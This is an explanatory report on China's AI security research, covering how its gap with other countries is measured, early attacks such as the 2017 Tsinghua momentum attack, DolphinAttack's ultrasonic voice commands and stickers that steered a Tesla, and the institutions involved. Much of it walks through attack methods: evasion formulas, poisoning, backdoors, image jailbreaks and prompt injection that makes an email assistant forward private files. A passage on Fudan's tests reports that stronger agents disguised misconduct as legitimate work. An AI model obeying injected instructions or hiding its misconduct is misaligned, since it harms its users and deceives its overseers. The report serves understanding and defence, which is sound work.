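# China's place in AI security research: how it compares with groups abroad and how the gap is measured

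## What is being compared when people speak of a gap in AI security research?

AI security research studies how people can attack AI systems and how builders can defend them. Its academic core is adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. Comparisons of China with other countries in this field reach different answers, and a single source can support two of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, publishes the *Research Almanac*, a public database of English-language papers. On the database's *Adversarial machine learning* page, China has far more papers than the United States, but on its *AI safety* page, China has far fewer.

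Both counts use the same collection, the same years and the same rule for crediting papers to countries. They differ in subject, but the difference is not obvious from the subjects' names.

### Attacks on systems that learn

Attacks on conventional software usually exploit mistakes in the code. A machine learning system can be vulnerable even when its code is sound, because its behaviour comes from data, and an attacker can tamper with that data or find inputs that the data did not prepare it for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the field to attacks that exploit this statistical side of AI. It leaves break-ins to the server running a model to conventional cybersecurity.

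In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to a model's input but not to the model itself. Slight alterations to the image of a stop sign, for instance, have caused vision systems to classify it as a speed limit sign. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. A spam filter learns from mail labeled good or bad, so an attacker who gets messages full of everyday words labeled bad could teach the filter to reject legitimate mail. In a backdoor attack, a less noticeable form of poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small mark in one corner, to some of the training images and gives them all the same false label. The finished model behaves normally until the mark appears in a new image, and then it gives the false label. The attacker must therefore be able to alter both the training data and the later input.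 Among attacks on predictive models (those that classify or forecast rather than generate text or images), Vassilev and colleagues know of no others that need both.

Someone with only ordinary access to a model can sometimes reconstruct part of it, or get it to repeat text it memorised in training, by sending it many questions and collecting the answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that rare or duplicated passages are especially exposed. A related attack, membership inference, only tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training set, which is harmful in itself if the records are medical.

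A jailbreak gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Recent progress of the security research for multimodal large models* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review, describes one for models that accept pictures as well as text. The attacker supplies a picture of a bomb and asks how to make the object shown, instead of naming it in words.

The victim of prompt injection is often the user. Suppose an assistant program summarises a person's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward all private files to a stranger. If the assistant follows it, the sender has hijacked the assistant. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define jailbreaking as making a model violate its safety policies, and prompt injection as making a model or application treat an attacker's content as instructions. The two can overlap, and the damage depends on what the system is allowed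 to do. Text that has no effect in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous to an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) with permission to write to a database.

Recent surveys sort these attacks by when they occur. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide a model's life into training, deployment and use. Attackers mostly poison data and plant backdoors during training. Around deployment, they can also alter the weights, the numbers that a finished model has learned, without touching any data. Evasion and the triggering of backdoors happen during use, which researchers call inference. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses similar stages: training, inference and service deployment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang split the same span into eight stages, because a poisoned document store calls for a different defence from poisoned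 training data.

The division matters for comparing countries because a research community could publish a great deal on backdoors in image classifiers and very little on prompt injection, and a single total for adversarial machine learning would not show the difference.

### Security, safety and AI for cybersecurity

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by whether there is an attacker. AI security concerns a system's resilience against intentional attacks, while AI safety concerns its ability to avoid unintended harm. They illustrate the difference with an analogy from communications. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals whether noise on the line has garbled the text, but it does not stop an enemy who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. Stopping the enemy takes a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving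 car may drive safely in normal traffic and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical system may keep its data secure and still give biased advice.

Sources differ on what they call AI safety and what they call AI security. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a broad expert assessment, includes malicious use under safety. The British government instead chose the word "security" in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

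ETO also uses the term broadly, which explains much of the puzzle in its database. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. This includes work on adversarial inputs, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and user training. The American lead in "AI safety" is therefore a lead in a much wider field, and resistance to attack is only one part of it.

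The two categories overlap less than the definition suggests. China has more papers under adversarial machine learning than under AI safety, so many of its adversarial machine learning papers cannot be in the safety count. ETO's rules may explain some of these exclusions, since they leave out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and make a paper less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains to make its case.

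The use of AI to attack or defend ordinary computers is a third field, easily mistaken for AI security. A model that spots intruders in network traffic is a cybersecurity tool, and ETO leaves such work out of its AI safety category. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) covers both fields but treats attacks on AI in a separate part. The two fields overlap in programs such as AI penetration testers, which break into a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) covers attacks on these programs themselves. A tester depends on untrusted material, so someone who controls what it reads can plant false observations or instructions there. Research on how well such an agent breaks into networks is AI for cybersecurity, while research on how to hijack the agent is AI security, and a country could be strong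 in one and weak in the other.

### One Chinese word for two English ones

Few languages separate safety from security as English does, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Comparisons of China with other countries that rely on translated documents therefore depend on which English word the translator chose.

The choice between "safety" and "security" matters in the English title of China's national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. CSET translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), but the standard's Chinese drafters had used "security" in their own English title. CSET's translators explain in a note that they preferred "safety" because the text deals mainly with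 accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

Neither word describes everything in the standard. It requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which is security by any definition. It also requires that at least 90 percent of sampled output be free of 31 listed risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of "core socialist values" come first on that list, and that providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test for the risks. Red-teaming ordinarily means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, but under this standard it includes checking that a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers. Someone counting carelessly might classify work done to comply with the standard as research on defence against attackers.

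Other translators have chosen differently. The English translation of the *AI Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) from NISSTC, China's national committee for information security standards, defaults to "security" wherever the meaning was debatable. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" in a passage about Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's worries, which most English speakers would call safety topics. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, avoids the choice. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* puts both words in the title of a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The academy also runs an *anquan* benchmark for AI models, and its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency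 of models to make things up, which does not involve an attacker.

Researchers' own reviews are equally broad. The English title of Guo and colleagues' review uses the phrase "security research", and its seven categories of risk run from adversarial examples, jailbreaks and backdoors to hallucination and bias. Its opening examples of security problems include a ChatGPT outage and an incident in which Samsung employees pasted confidential chip code into the chatbot. This breadth reflects vocabulary more than confusion. *On large language models safety, security, and privacy* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in an English-language journal published in China, distinguishes safety from security.

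### "Domestic and international"

Chinese reviews of a research field commonly survey work *guoneiwai* (国内外), literally "inside and outside the country", translated as "domestic and international" or "domestic and foreign". The grant system probably encourages the habit. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, asks applicants in an older version of its application form (*国家自然科学基金申请书*) to analyse the state of research at home and abroad.

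The phrase leaves unclear which places count as "outside". Chinese regulation often uses a different word, *jingwai* (境外), which covers everywhere outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Hong Kong laboratory can therefore be classed as domestic in one document and foreign in another.

In practice, "outside" tends to mean a few places. Guo and colleagues give ChatGPT, Llama and two Chinese systems as examples of "domestic and foreign" models, so every foreign example is American. The CAICT report that Ding translated draws on a jailbreak study from CISPA, a German information security centre, on a list of language-model vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and on Stanford University's AI Index.

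The best-known models and most-cited papers get the most attention, and few countries produce many of either. The United States has nearly four times as many highly cited papers on adversarial machine learning as Britain, the next country outside China, according to ETO. Germany, Canada and Singapore are also among the ten leading countries, and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University is the only organisation outside China among the ten that publish most on the subject. India ranks third by number of papers, but other researchers cite them much less often, so a review that follows citations will miss most of them. "International" in this literature therefore means something closer to the United States plus a few European, Canadian and Singaporean groups than to the whole world outside China.

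The two sides also overlap. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey with 48 authors, includes researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and the University of Melbourne, and CISPA lists it among its own publications. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the database counts a paper once for every country in which at least one author has an institution, whatever the author's nationality. Papers that a Chinese researcher writes after moving to an institution in Texas therefore count toward the American total.

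### Five kinds of indicator

Even when the subject and the two sides are settled, a comparison depends on what is measured. ETO warns users not to decide from its publication data alone which country is "ahead" or "behind". People use five kinds of evidence to judge the gap.

- Resources, meaning researchers, money, computing power and access to advanced models, can show how much work a country is able to do, but not whether it does that work or does it well.
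- Publications can show how much open research a country's institutions produce and on which topics, but not how good it is, nor what companies and militaries keep to themselves. ETO's counts also leave out papers that have neither a title nor an abstract in English, a gap that matters most for China.
- Influence, which analysts usually measure by citations, can show whose papers other researchers take notice of, but not whether the findings are correct or whether anyone uses them outside academic work.
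- Adopted tools and methods can show whose work practitioners rely on, but not how much good research never became a tool. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit, two programs for testing how models stand up to attack, are examples, and so is OWASP's list when a Chinese state institute cites it.
- The tested strength of deployed models can show how well a country's products withstand particular attacks on the day of the test, but not how capable its researchers are, since a company may leave out defences that its own country's universities invented, or use ones from abroad.

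## How did the field begin, and when did Chinese groups join it?

American and European researchers identified most of the basic problems of adversarial machine learning between 2004 and 2014. Chinese groups became prominent in 2017, at first by solving problems that others had set. That year a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three parts of a contest that Google organised. By 2021, Chinese organisations were running large contests of their own.

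### From spam filters to photographs

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history by two early contributors at the University of Cagliari in Italy, traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that give each word a weight and add the weights up. A spammer could defeat such a filter with a few well-chosen changes and still leave the message easy to read. Matsumoto and colleagues in Japan had set an even earlier precedent by fooling identity checks with fake fingerprints made of a plastic-like material.

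In 2006 Barreno and colleagues distinguished poisoning from evasion, a division researchers still use. At first, poisoning threatened only simple detectors of unusual behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended it to the support vector machine, one of the most popular classifiers of the time, which draws a boundary between two classes of examples. The attacker calculates which false example would distort that boundary most if added to the training set. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) covers both evasion and poisoning of the same classifier.

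The field drew much wider attention after Szegedy and colleagues showed, in work from 2013 and 2014, that changes too small to see could fool deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. Many later papers treat this as the start of the field, but Biggio and Roli object that those papers rediscovered effects security researchers already knew.

Goodfellow and colleagues soon found a very cheap way to make such images, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the model's error. The attacker moves every value by the same tiny amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error:

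x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image and ∇J is the gradient of the error. In the best-known example, a network's classification of an image changed from panda, with 57.7% confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

An attack that changes an image in a single step often fails. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that attackers who take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time, almost always succeed against a model they can fully inspect. By 2017 Madry and colleagues had strengthened this method by starting from a random point near the image, and Carlini and Wagner had built a slower attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

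The most popular defence was adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered images to the training data. But a model trained only on attacks against itself may learn to make its gradient useless to attackers while still making nearly all the same mistakes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) largely overcame this weakness by also using altered images made against several other models.

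### The 2017 contest

By then China had plenty of people who could work on neural networks. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, counted papers by keyword and found that China's yearly output on AI topics matched that of the United States between 2008 and 2009. China's choice of topics trailed the American one through the 2000s, but the two were similar after 2010. These figures probably understate China's part because they leave out papers in Chinese. This background may explain why Chinese groups could enter the field so quickly once its main target became image-recognition networks.

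In May 2017 Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, announced a contest for that year's NeurIPS (then called NIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The contest closed on October 1. Some teams submitted programs that altered images to make a classifier give them any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Others submitted classifiers meant to resist the alterations. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images. Attackers could not query the classifiers they would face.

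They therefore had to rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool others. Repeated small steps were bad at this, because the search settles on quirks of the model it can see. The Tsinghua team's remedy, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe, was to keep a running memory of earlier gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

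xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

At each step t, the program divides the new gradient by its size, adds it to the accumulated direction g, and then moves the image by a small amount α. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep. Accumulation strengthens directions that keep recurring and cancels out accidental ones. Images made with this method against one standard network, Inception v3, fooled a second, Inception v4, 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for repeated steps without accumulation and 28.2% for a single step.

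The team also attacked several models at once, reasoning that an image that fools them all probably exploits a weakness they share. Its entry in the open-ended attack track used eight networks, including some that were adversarially trained. Attacking several models helped little in the other attack track, where the attacker needs a particular wrong label. The team saw no transfer to other models there, so it attacked commonly used networks in the hope that defenders had built on them.

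Tsinghua's defence used a second network to clean each image before classification. Ordinary cleaning leaves traces of noise, which grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. To limit this, Tsinghua trained the cleaner so that the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image would match its response to the original, unattacked image. The entry, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), combined four classifiers, each with its own cleaner.

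Kurakin and colleagues published these results, in which 100% would mean success on every image:

| Track | Entries | Tsinghua (first) | Second place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Attack, any wrong label | 91 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Attack, chosen wrong label | 65 | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |

Tsinghua's lead was narrower than its three first places suggest. In the open-ended attack track, it finished half a point ahead of Sangxia Huang, who worked for Sony in Sweden. Its defence had the best average score, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it, while the defence in 24th place never fell below 53.6%. The attackers also did not know which defences they faced, and Kurakin and colleagues note that defences which clean the input tend to fail against someone who knows about them.

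The national labels were already slightly imprecise. An Intel researcher in China co-authored the momentum paper, and a researcher at Baidu's American laboratory was on the mostly American team that came second in defence.

Other researchers noticed the result because they could try to improve on the momentum attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) added random changes of image size to the attack and tested the new method against the contest's leading defences and baselines. It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for Tsinghua's winning entry. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still gives the cleaning network a separate entry.

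The next year, a team based mostly at American universities took first place for robust models in a NeurIPS contest, out of about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to defeat the team's method, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), than to defeat the runner-up.

The clearest change was that Chinese groups were now writing the rules. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), written partly by Tsinghua researchers, describes a contest on Tianchi, a platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The contest drew 3,007 submissions from about 100 teams. The organisers defined a realistic attack differently from Google. They dropped its strict limit on pixel changes and judged entries on how often they succeeded, how well they transferred and how natural the altered images looked. One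 team came second despite having the lowest success rate of the top five in the first two stages, because most of its images looked good.

### Ultrasound and road stickers

Two other early Chinese attacks became known because they worked on products that people owned. The first, *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017), came from Zhejiang University. Earlier researchers had disguised commands to voice assistants as noise, but a person in the room could still hear the noise. *DolphinAttack* made the commands inaudible by moving them above 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing.

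A phone should ignore such sounds, and some earlier work had considered it impossible for one to pick up a voice at these frequencies. The trick depends on a small imperfection in microphones. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the incoming sound s, but a real one also adds a little of its square, so that the output is A·s + B·s². The attacker sends

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

where m(t) is the spoken command and f is an ultrasonic frequency. Nothing in this sound is audible. Squaring it, however, produces the term B·m(t), which is the command at its original pitch, along with some distortion and more ultrasound. The phone's own filter then removes the ultrasound and passes the command to the speech recogniser.

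The team tested seven speech systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on 16 kinds of device. Its silent commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and interfered with an Audi's navigation system. The attack required a suitable loudspeaker near the device but no physical contact. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) credits the team with the first silent attack of this kind.

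Whether DolphinAttack counts as AI security depends on the definition. The speech recogniser worked correctly, and the fault was in the microphone circuit. Under a strict definition, which covers only attacks on what a system has learned, it is hardware security. DolphinAttack shows that some Chinese groups came to AI systems from that older field, while the Tsinghua team came from machine learning.

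The second attack came from Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet firm Tencent. The lab had been breaking into Teslas since 2016. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers three experiments on a Model S, two of them with adversarial examples.

Tesla's automatic wipers used a neural network instead of a rain sensor. The network estimated the chance of rain from a camera image, as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers could not compute its gradient, and each trial on the car took at least a second, which was too slow for the usual ways of estimating it. They started with 50 random patterns of noise and repeatedly moved each towards the best patterns found so far. The rain score of a dry scene rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and the wipers ran fast, although a person could hardly tell the altered picture from the original. That experiment fed the altered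 picture straight into the car's computer. To repeat it in the physical world, the team showed patterns on a television in front of the car and used the car's reactions to improve them.

The lane experiment was more alarming. The researchers first tried to hide a lane marking from the car, but the only patches that worked were ones a driver would probably notice, so they concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust. They then placed three small stickers on the road at a junction, which were enough to make the car detect a lane that did not exist and steer towards the oncoming side.

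In the third experiment, the researchers steered the car with a wireless gamepad. This required a conventional break-in to the car's computer, and Tesla fixed the vulnerability. The other two attacks didn't require a break-in to the target car, although the team had used one to study the software. Tesla dismissed both. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the findings, it said that a customer can switch the wipers to manual and a driver can override Autopilot at any time. Elon Musk praised the work, writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual" in a post that the South China Morning Post and The Register (2019) both quoted.

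### What governments asked for

The Chinese government did not start this work. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, the same month Google opened its contest. The Zhejiang paper appeared in August. That was too little time for either team's research to have grown out of the plan.

The plan was mainly a programme for industry, with a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for China's core AI industries by 2030. On security, it proposed a system for regulating and assessing AI, early warning of risks, and more research on protecting AI products from attack. A more specific action plan for 2018–2020 included shared vulnerability databases, as well as security testing and attack detection for products such as connected cars and smart homes.

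Work on standards followed in 2018, when the standards committee NISSTC, also known as TC260, began its first research project on AI security standards. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that the committee formally released its white paper on the subject on December 27, 2019, with 29 companies and institutions as co-authors. They included Tsinghua, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary.

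The white paper covers adversarial examples, poisoning and model theft, and its example of a physical attack is an American experiment with altered stop signs. It acknowledges that China had no official security standard for AI itself, only standards for applications such as iris scanners and for supporting matters such as personal data. It proposes writing the most urgent standards first and ordering them according to security incidents. By 2024, security and governance formed one of the seven parts of China's national system of AI standards, according to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025).

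The American programmes of the same period funded research on narrower technical questions. Iriarte (2019) explained in *DARPA aims to develop defenses to thwart attempts to deceive machine learning* that existing defences worked only against the particular attacks they were designed for. DARPA, the US military's research agency, created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop more general ones.

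Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the DARPA program's teams, in what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The University of Maryland received $3.1 million. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, lists mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed among the team's goals. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to develop ways to detect whether a finished model contains a backdoor.

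The two countries' spending is hard to compare. GARD's published awards are only part of a larger total, and the Chinese documents set out policy rather than research budgets. Chinese university groups could also apply for ordinary grants from bodies such as the National Natural Science Foundation, so support for this subject was probably spread over many separate projects. The difference in purpose is clearer. Washington hired teams to answer questions researchers had already posed, while Beijing's plans concentrated on what regulators and manufacturers would need.

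### The turn to language models and agents

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the field turned to systems that read and write text, and American and European groups again defined many of the early problems. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues, some of them at the German centre CISPA, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of a chatbot that read it. That July Andy Zou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, automated jailbreaking with a program that added a string of apparently meaningless text to a forbidden request and adjusted it until open-weight models complied. The same string often worked on ChatGPT and other models whose weights the researchers could not inspect.

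Chinese groups followed within months. In April 2023, a Tsinghua team published a safety test for Chinese language models. The test included hostile instructions as well as ordinary risky questions.

Skills learned from attacking image models carried over only partly to language models. Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Zou and colleagues could use the gradient only to suggest replacements, which their program then had to try out. Their other main idea was to tune an attack on several known models so that it would also work on an unknown one, a method that entrants in Google's 2017 contest would have recognized.

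Chatbots that accept pictures gave researchers a more direct use for the older skills. Yinpeng Dong, the first author of the momentum paper, returned to transfer attacks in 2023 with colleagues at Tsinghua. They altered images to fool vision models they could inspect, then gave those images to commercial chatbots. Google's Bard described 22% of the images wrongly, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%.

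Many newer attacks need no calculation of this kind. The picture of a bomb in Guo and colleagues' jailbreak can be an ordinary photograph, and prompt injection against an agent may take only a sentence of plain text. Ten years' experience with invisible noise is of little use for these attacks. Experience with poisoning is still more useful, because language models also learn from data that outsiders can alter.

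## Who does AI security research in China?

Several kinds of institution do AI security research in China. Universities devise many of the attacks and defences, state-backed laboratories build tests and monitoring tools, companies protect their own products, and government bodies examine models, issue warnings and draft standards. These roles overlap a great deal. For example, Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the national working group that plans AI security standards.

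### Universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

Several groups at Tsinghua University work on AI security. Zhu Jun, a machine learning professor, co-wrote the momentum attack that won Google's 2017 contest. Huang Minlie's language research group wrote the 2023 safety test for Chinese models. Tsinghua researchers also work with companies, and in February 2026 they and Tencent published *The Missing Half*, on safety risks that arise while a model is still in training. AI Safety in China, the English-language newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, included it among twelve recent papers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

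At Fudan University in Shanghai, a team around Yang Min, a dean of computer science, works on ways to test AI agents in simulated workplaces. Building a simulation by hand is slow, and a language model that improvises one may contradict itself. The team's system, AutoControl Arena, uses ordinary program code for the parts that must stay consistent, such as files and databases, and a language model only for dialogue and other changeable content. In these tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate work. The tests involve no attacker, so this is safety research more than security research, though both matter to a bank choosing an agent.

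Zhejiang University, where Xu Wenyuan's laboratory produced DolphinAttack, now has groups that repair language models. Further training on a customer's own data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safety at One Shot*, from January 2026, describes a repair that needs only one training example. A Peking University team published work in March on reviving safety mechanisms that remain hidden inside a model after such training. Tianjin University's AIR detects incidents while an agent is running, guides the agent through containing the damage, and writes a new rule to block the same failure. According to AI Safety in China, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause.

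Other universities specialise in attacks on the models themselves. Wu Baoyuan, at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is the first author of the 2026 survey that sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle. His group also maintains BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences that lets researchers compare them under the same conditions. Wang Qian at Wuhan University and Hu Shengshan at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, also in Wuhan, lead other groups in this area.

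The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national network of research institutes. Its Institute of Information Engineering in Beijing works on attacks and defences. Its Institute of Automation employs Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI, ethics and AI safety and has briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Zeng also directs a municipal laboratory, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

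### State-backed laboratories

The Shanghai AI Laboratory works on a larger scale than most university groups and releases what it builds. Its AgentDoG is a guardrail, a program that watches another AI system for unsafe behaviour. An ordinary guardrail only labels behaviour safe or unsafe, while AgentDoG also identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. If an agent has leaked a file, its operator can see whether the agent misread the request or obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. AgentDoG did better at this diagnosis than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though both are general-purpose models. The laboratory released it in three sizes, along with a test set of 500 human-checked records of agents at work.

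The laboratory also studies the dangers of the most advanced models. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a plan for managing these risks, along with results from the laboratory's own tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

Zeng's institute in Beijing serves the city government and appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. Despite its English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, it is not China's national AI safety institute. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, another state-backed body, is better known for its computing clusters and its test range for network attacks than for research on attacks on AI models.

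### Company teams

Most Chinese developers have treated AI safety as a branch of corporate compliance. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, departed from this in October 2026, when its research unit, Seed, set up a separate department for alignment (making models act as people intend) and for preparing against dangerous capabilities. Yan Lin heads the department and reports directly to Seed's chief, Wu Yonghui. *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* (2026), in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, cites Chinese press reports that no other frontier laboratory in the country had created such a department.

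The new department has absorbed ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team and part of its chatbot team, so some of the growth is reorganisation. *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (The News International, 2026) reported that the department also planned to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised it computing power comparable to what the teams building its leading models have. If Seed keeps this promise, the computing power will matter more than ten recruits, because realistic attacks on a large model need a lot of it.

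Companies without a separate department also do this work. Alibaba described its red-teaming and content-screening tools in a 2025 report, according to AI Safety in China. Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked Tesla's Autopilot, and other Tencent researchers publish with universities. Baidu released AdvBox, a toolbox for making adversarial examples. The antivirus company 360 came to AI from conventional hacking, and by 2017 its researchers were reporting ordinary bugs in the software libraries that neural networks run on.

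Company promises are a weaker sign of activity. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed these commitments in July 2025. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed separate international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had yet fulfilled them. Companies in other countries also had a patchy record of compliance.

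### Government testers

CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, is the most visible government tester. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The original covered content, resistance to attack and particular applications. The new version adds agents, use in sectors such as energy and finance, and what CAICT calls frontier safety, which includes deception and loss of human control.

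According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register for testing, which CAICT scheduled for June and July, and then receive certificates. The process is more like product certification than an investigation of models that companies haven't submitted. CAICT has usually published results without company names, so outsiders cannot tell which products did badly. The newsletter AI Safety in China also reports that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark.

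CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response centre, warns the public about flaws and tells organisations how to respond. The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security works for the police and helps write AI security standards. Local governments are also adding their own bodies. *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026), published by the Beijing Municipal Government, reports the opening of one in the capital.

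### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes in November 2023. China's counterpart, known in English as the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its founders joined existing institutions into a network instead of creating a new agency, and its Chinese name uses the word for "network".

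*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses interviews and Chinese documents to reconstruct how the institute works. Its members include Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide support services, or represent industrial development in a group otherwise focused on safety.

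Tsinghua University is at the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has publicly championed it, though its website does not name her. She has written that it has government support, but it is unclear which ministry gave that support.

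The association does not appear to do research itself. As of June 2025 it had no staff, budget or research team of its own, and it did not test models, although several members did. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. The association's structure is closer to that of the institutes in Canada, France and India, which also spread the work over existing organisations. Like the earliest institutes, it is concerned with catastrophic risks, which France and India did not emphasise when they announced theirs.

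The association's main function is to represent China abroad. The document its members presented in Paris deals with disinformation, terrorist use of AI and warning thresholds for dangerous systems. Its closest link to AI security is a call for international research networks and an exchange of technical tools. The association has since taken on some work in China. It hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), and companies renewed their safety commitments under its name. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has confirmed that a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization now exists in Shanghai, which gives China another new channel for such diplomacy.

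Treating the association as a national laboratory would mean counting its members' work twice. But Singer and colleagues expect its main effect to be giving those members more influence, which would not appear in any count of papers.

### The standards committee

TC260, the committee that issued the 2019 white paper on AI security standards, has more practical influence over companies. It drafts national cybersecurity standards with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Many of its standards are formally voluntary, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to follow them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has been slow to make new binding rules on AI and has instead kept its influence through the committee's documents.

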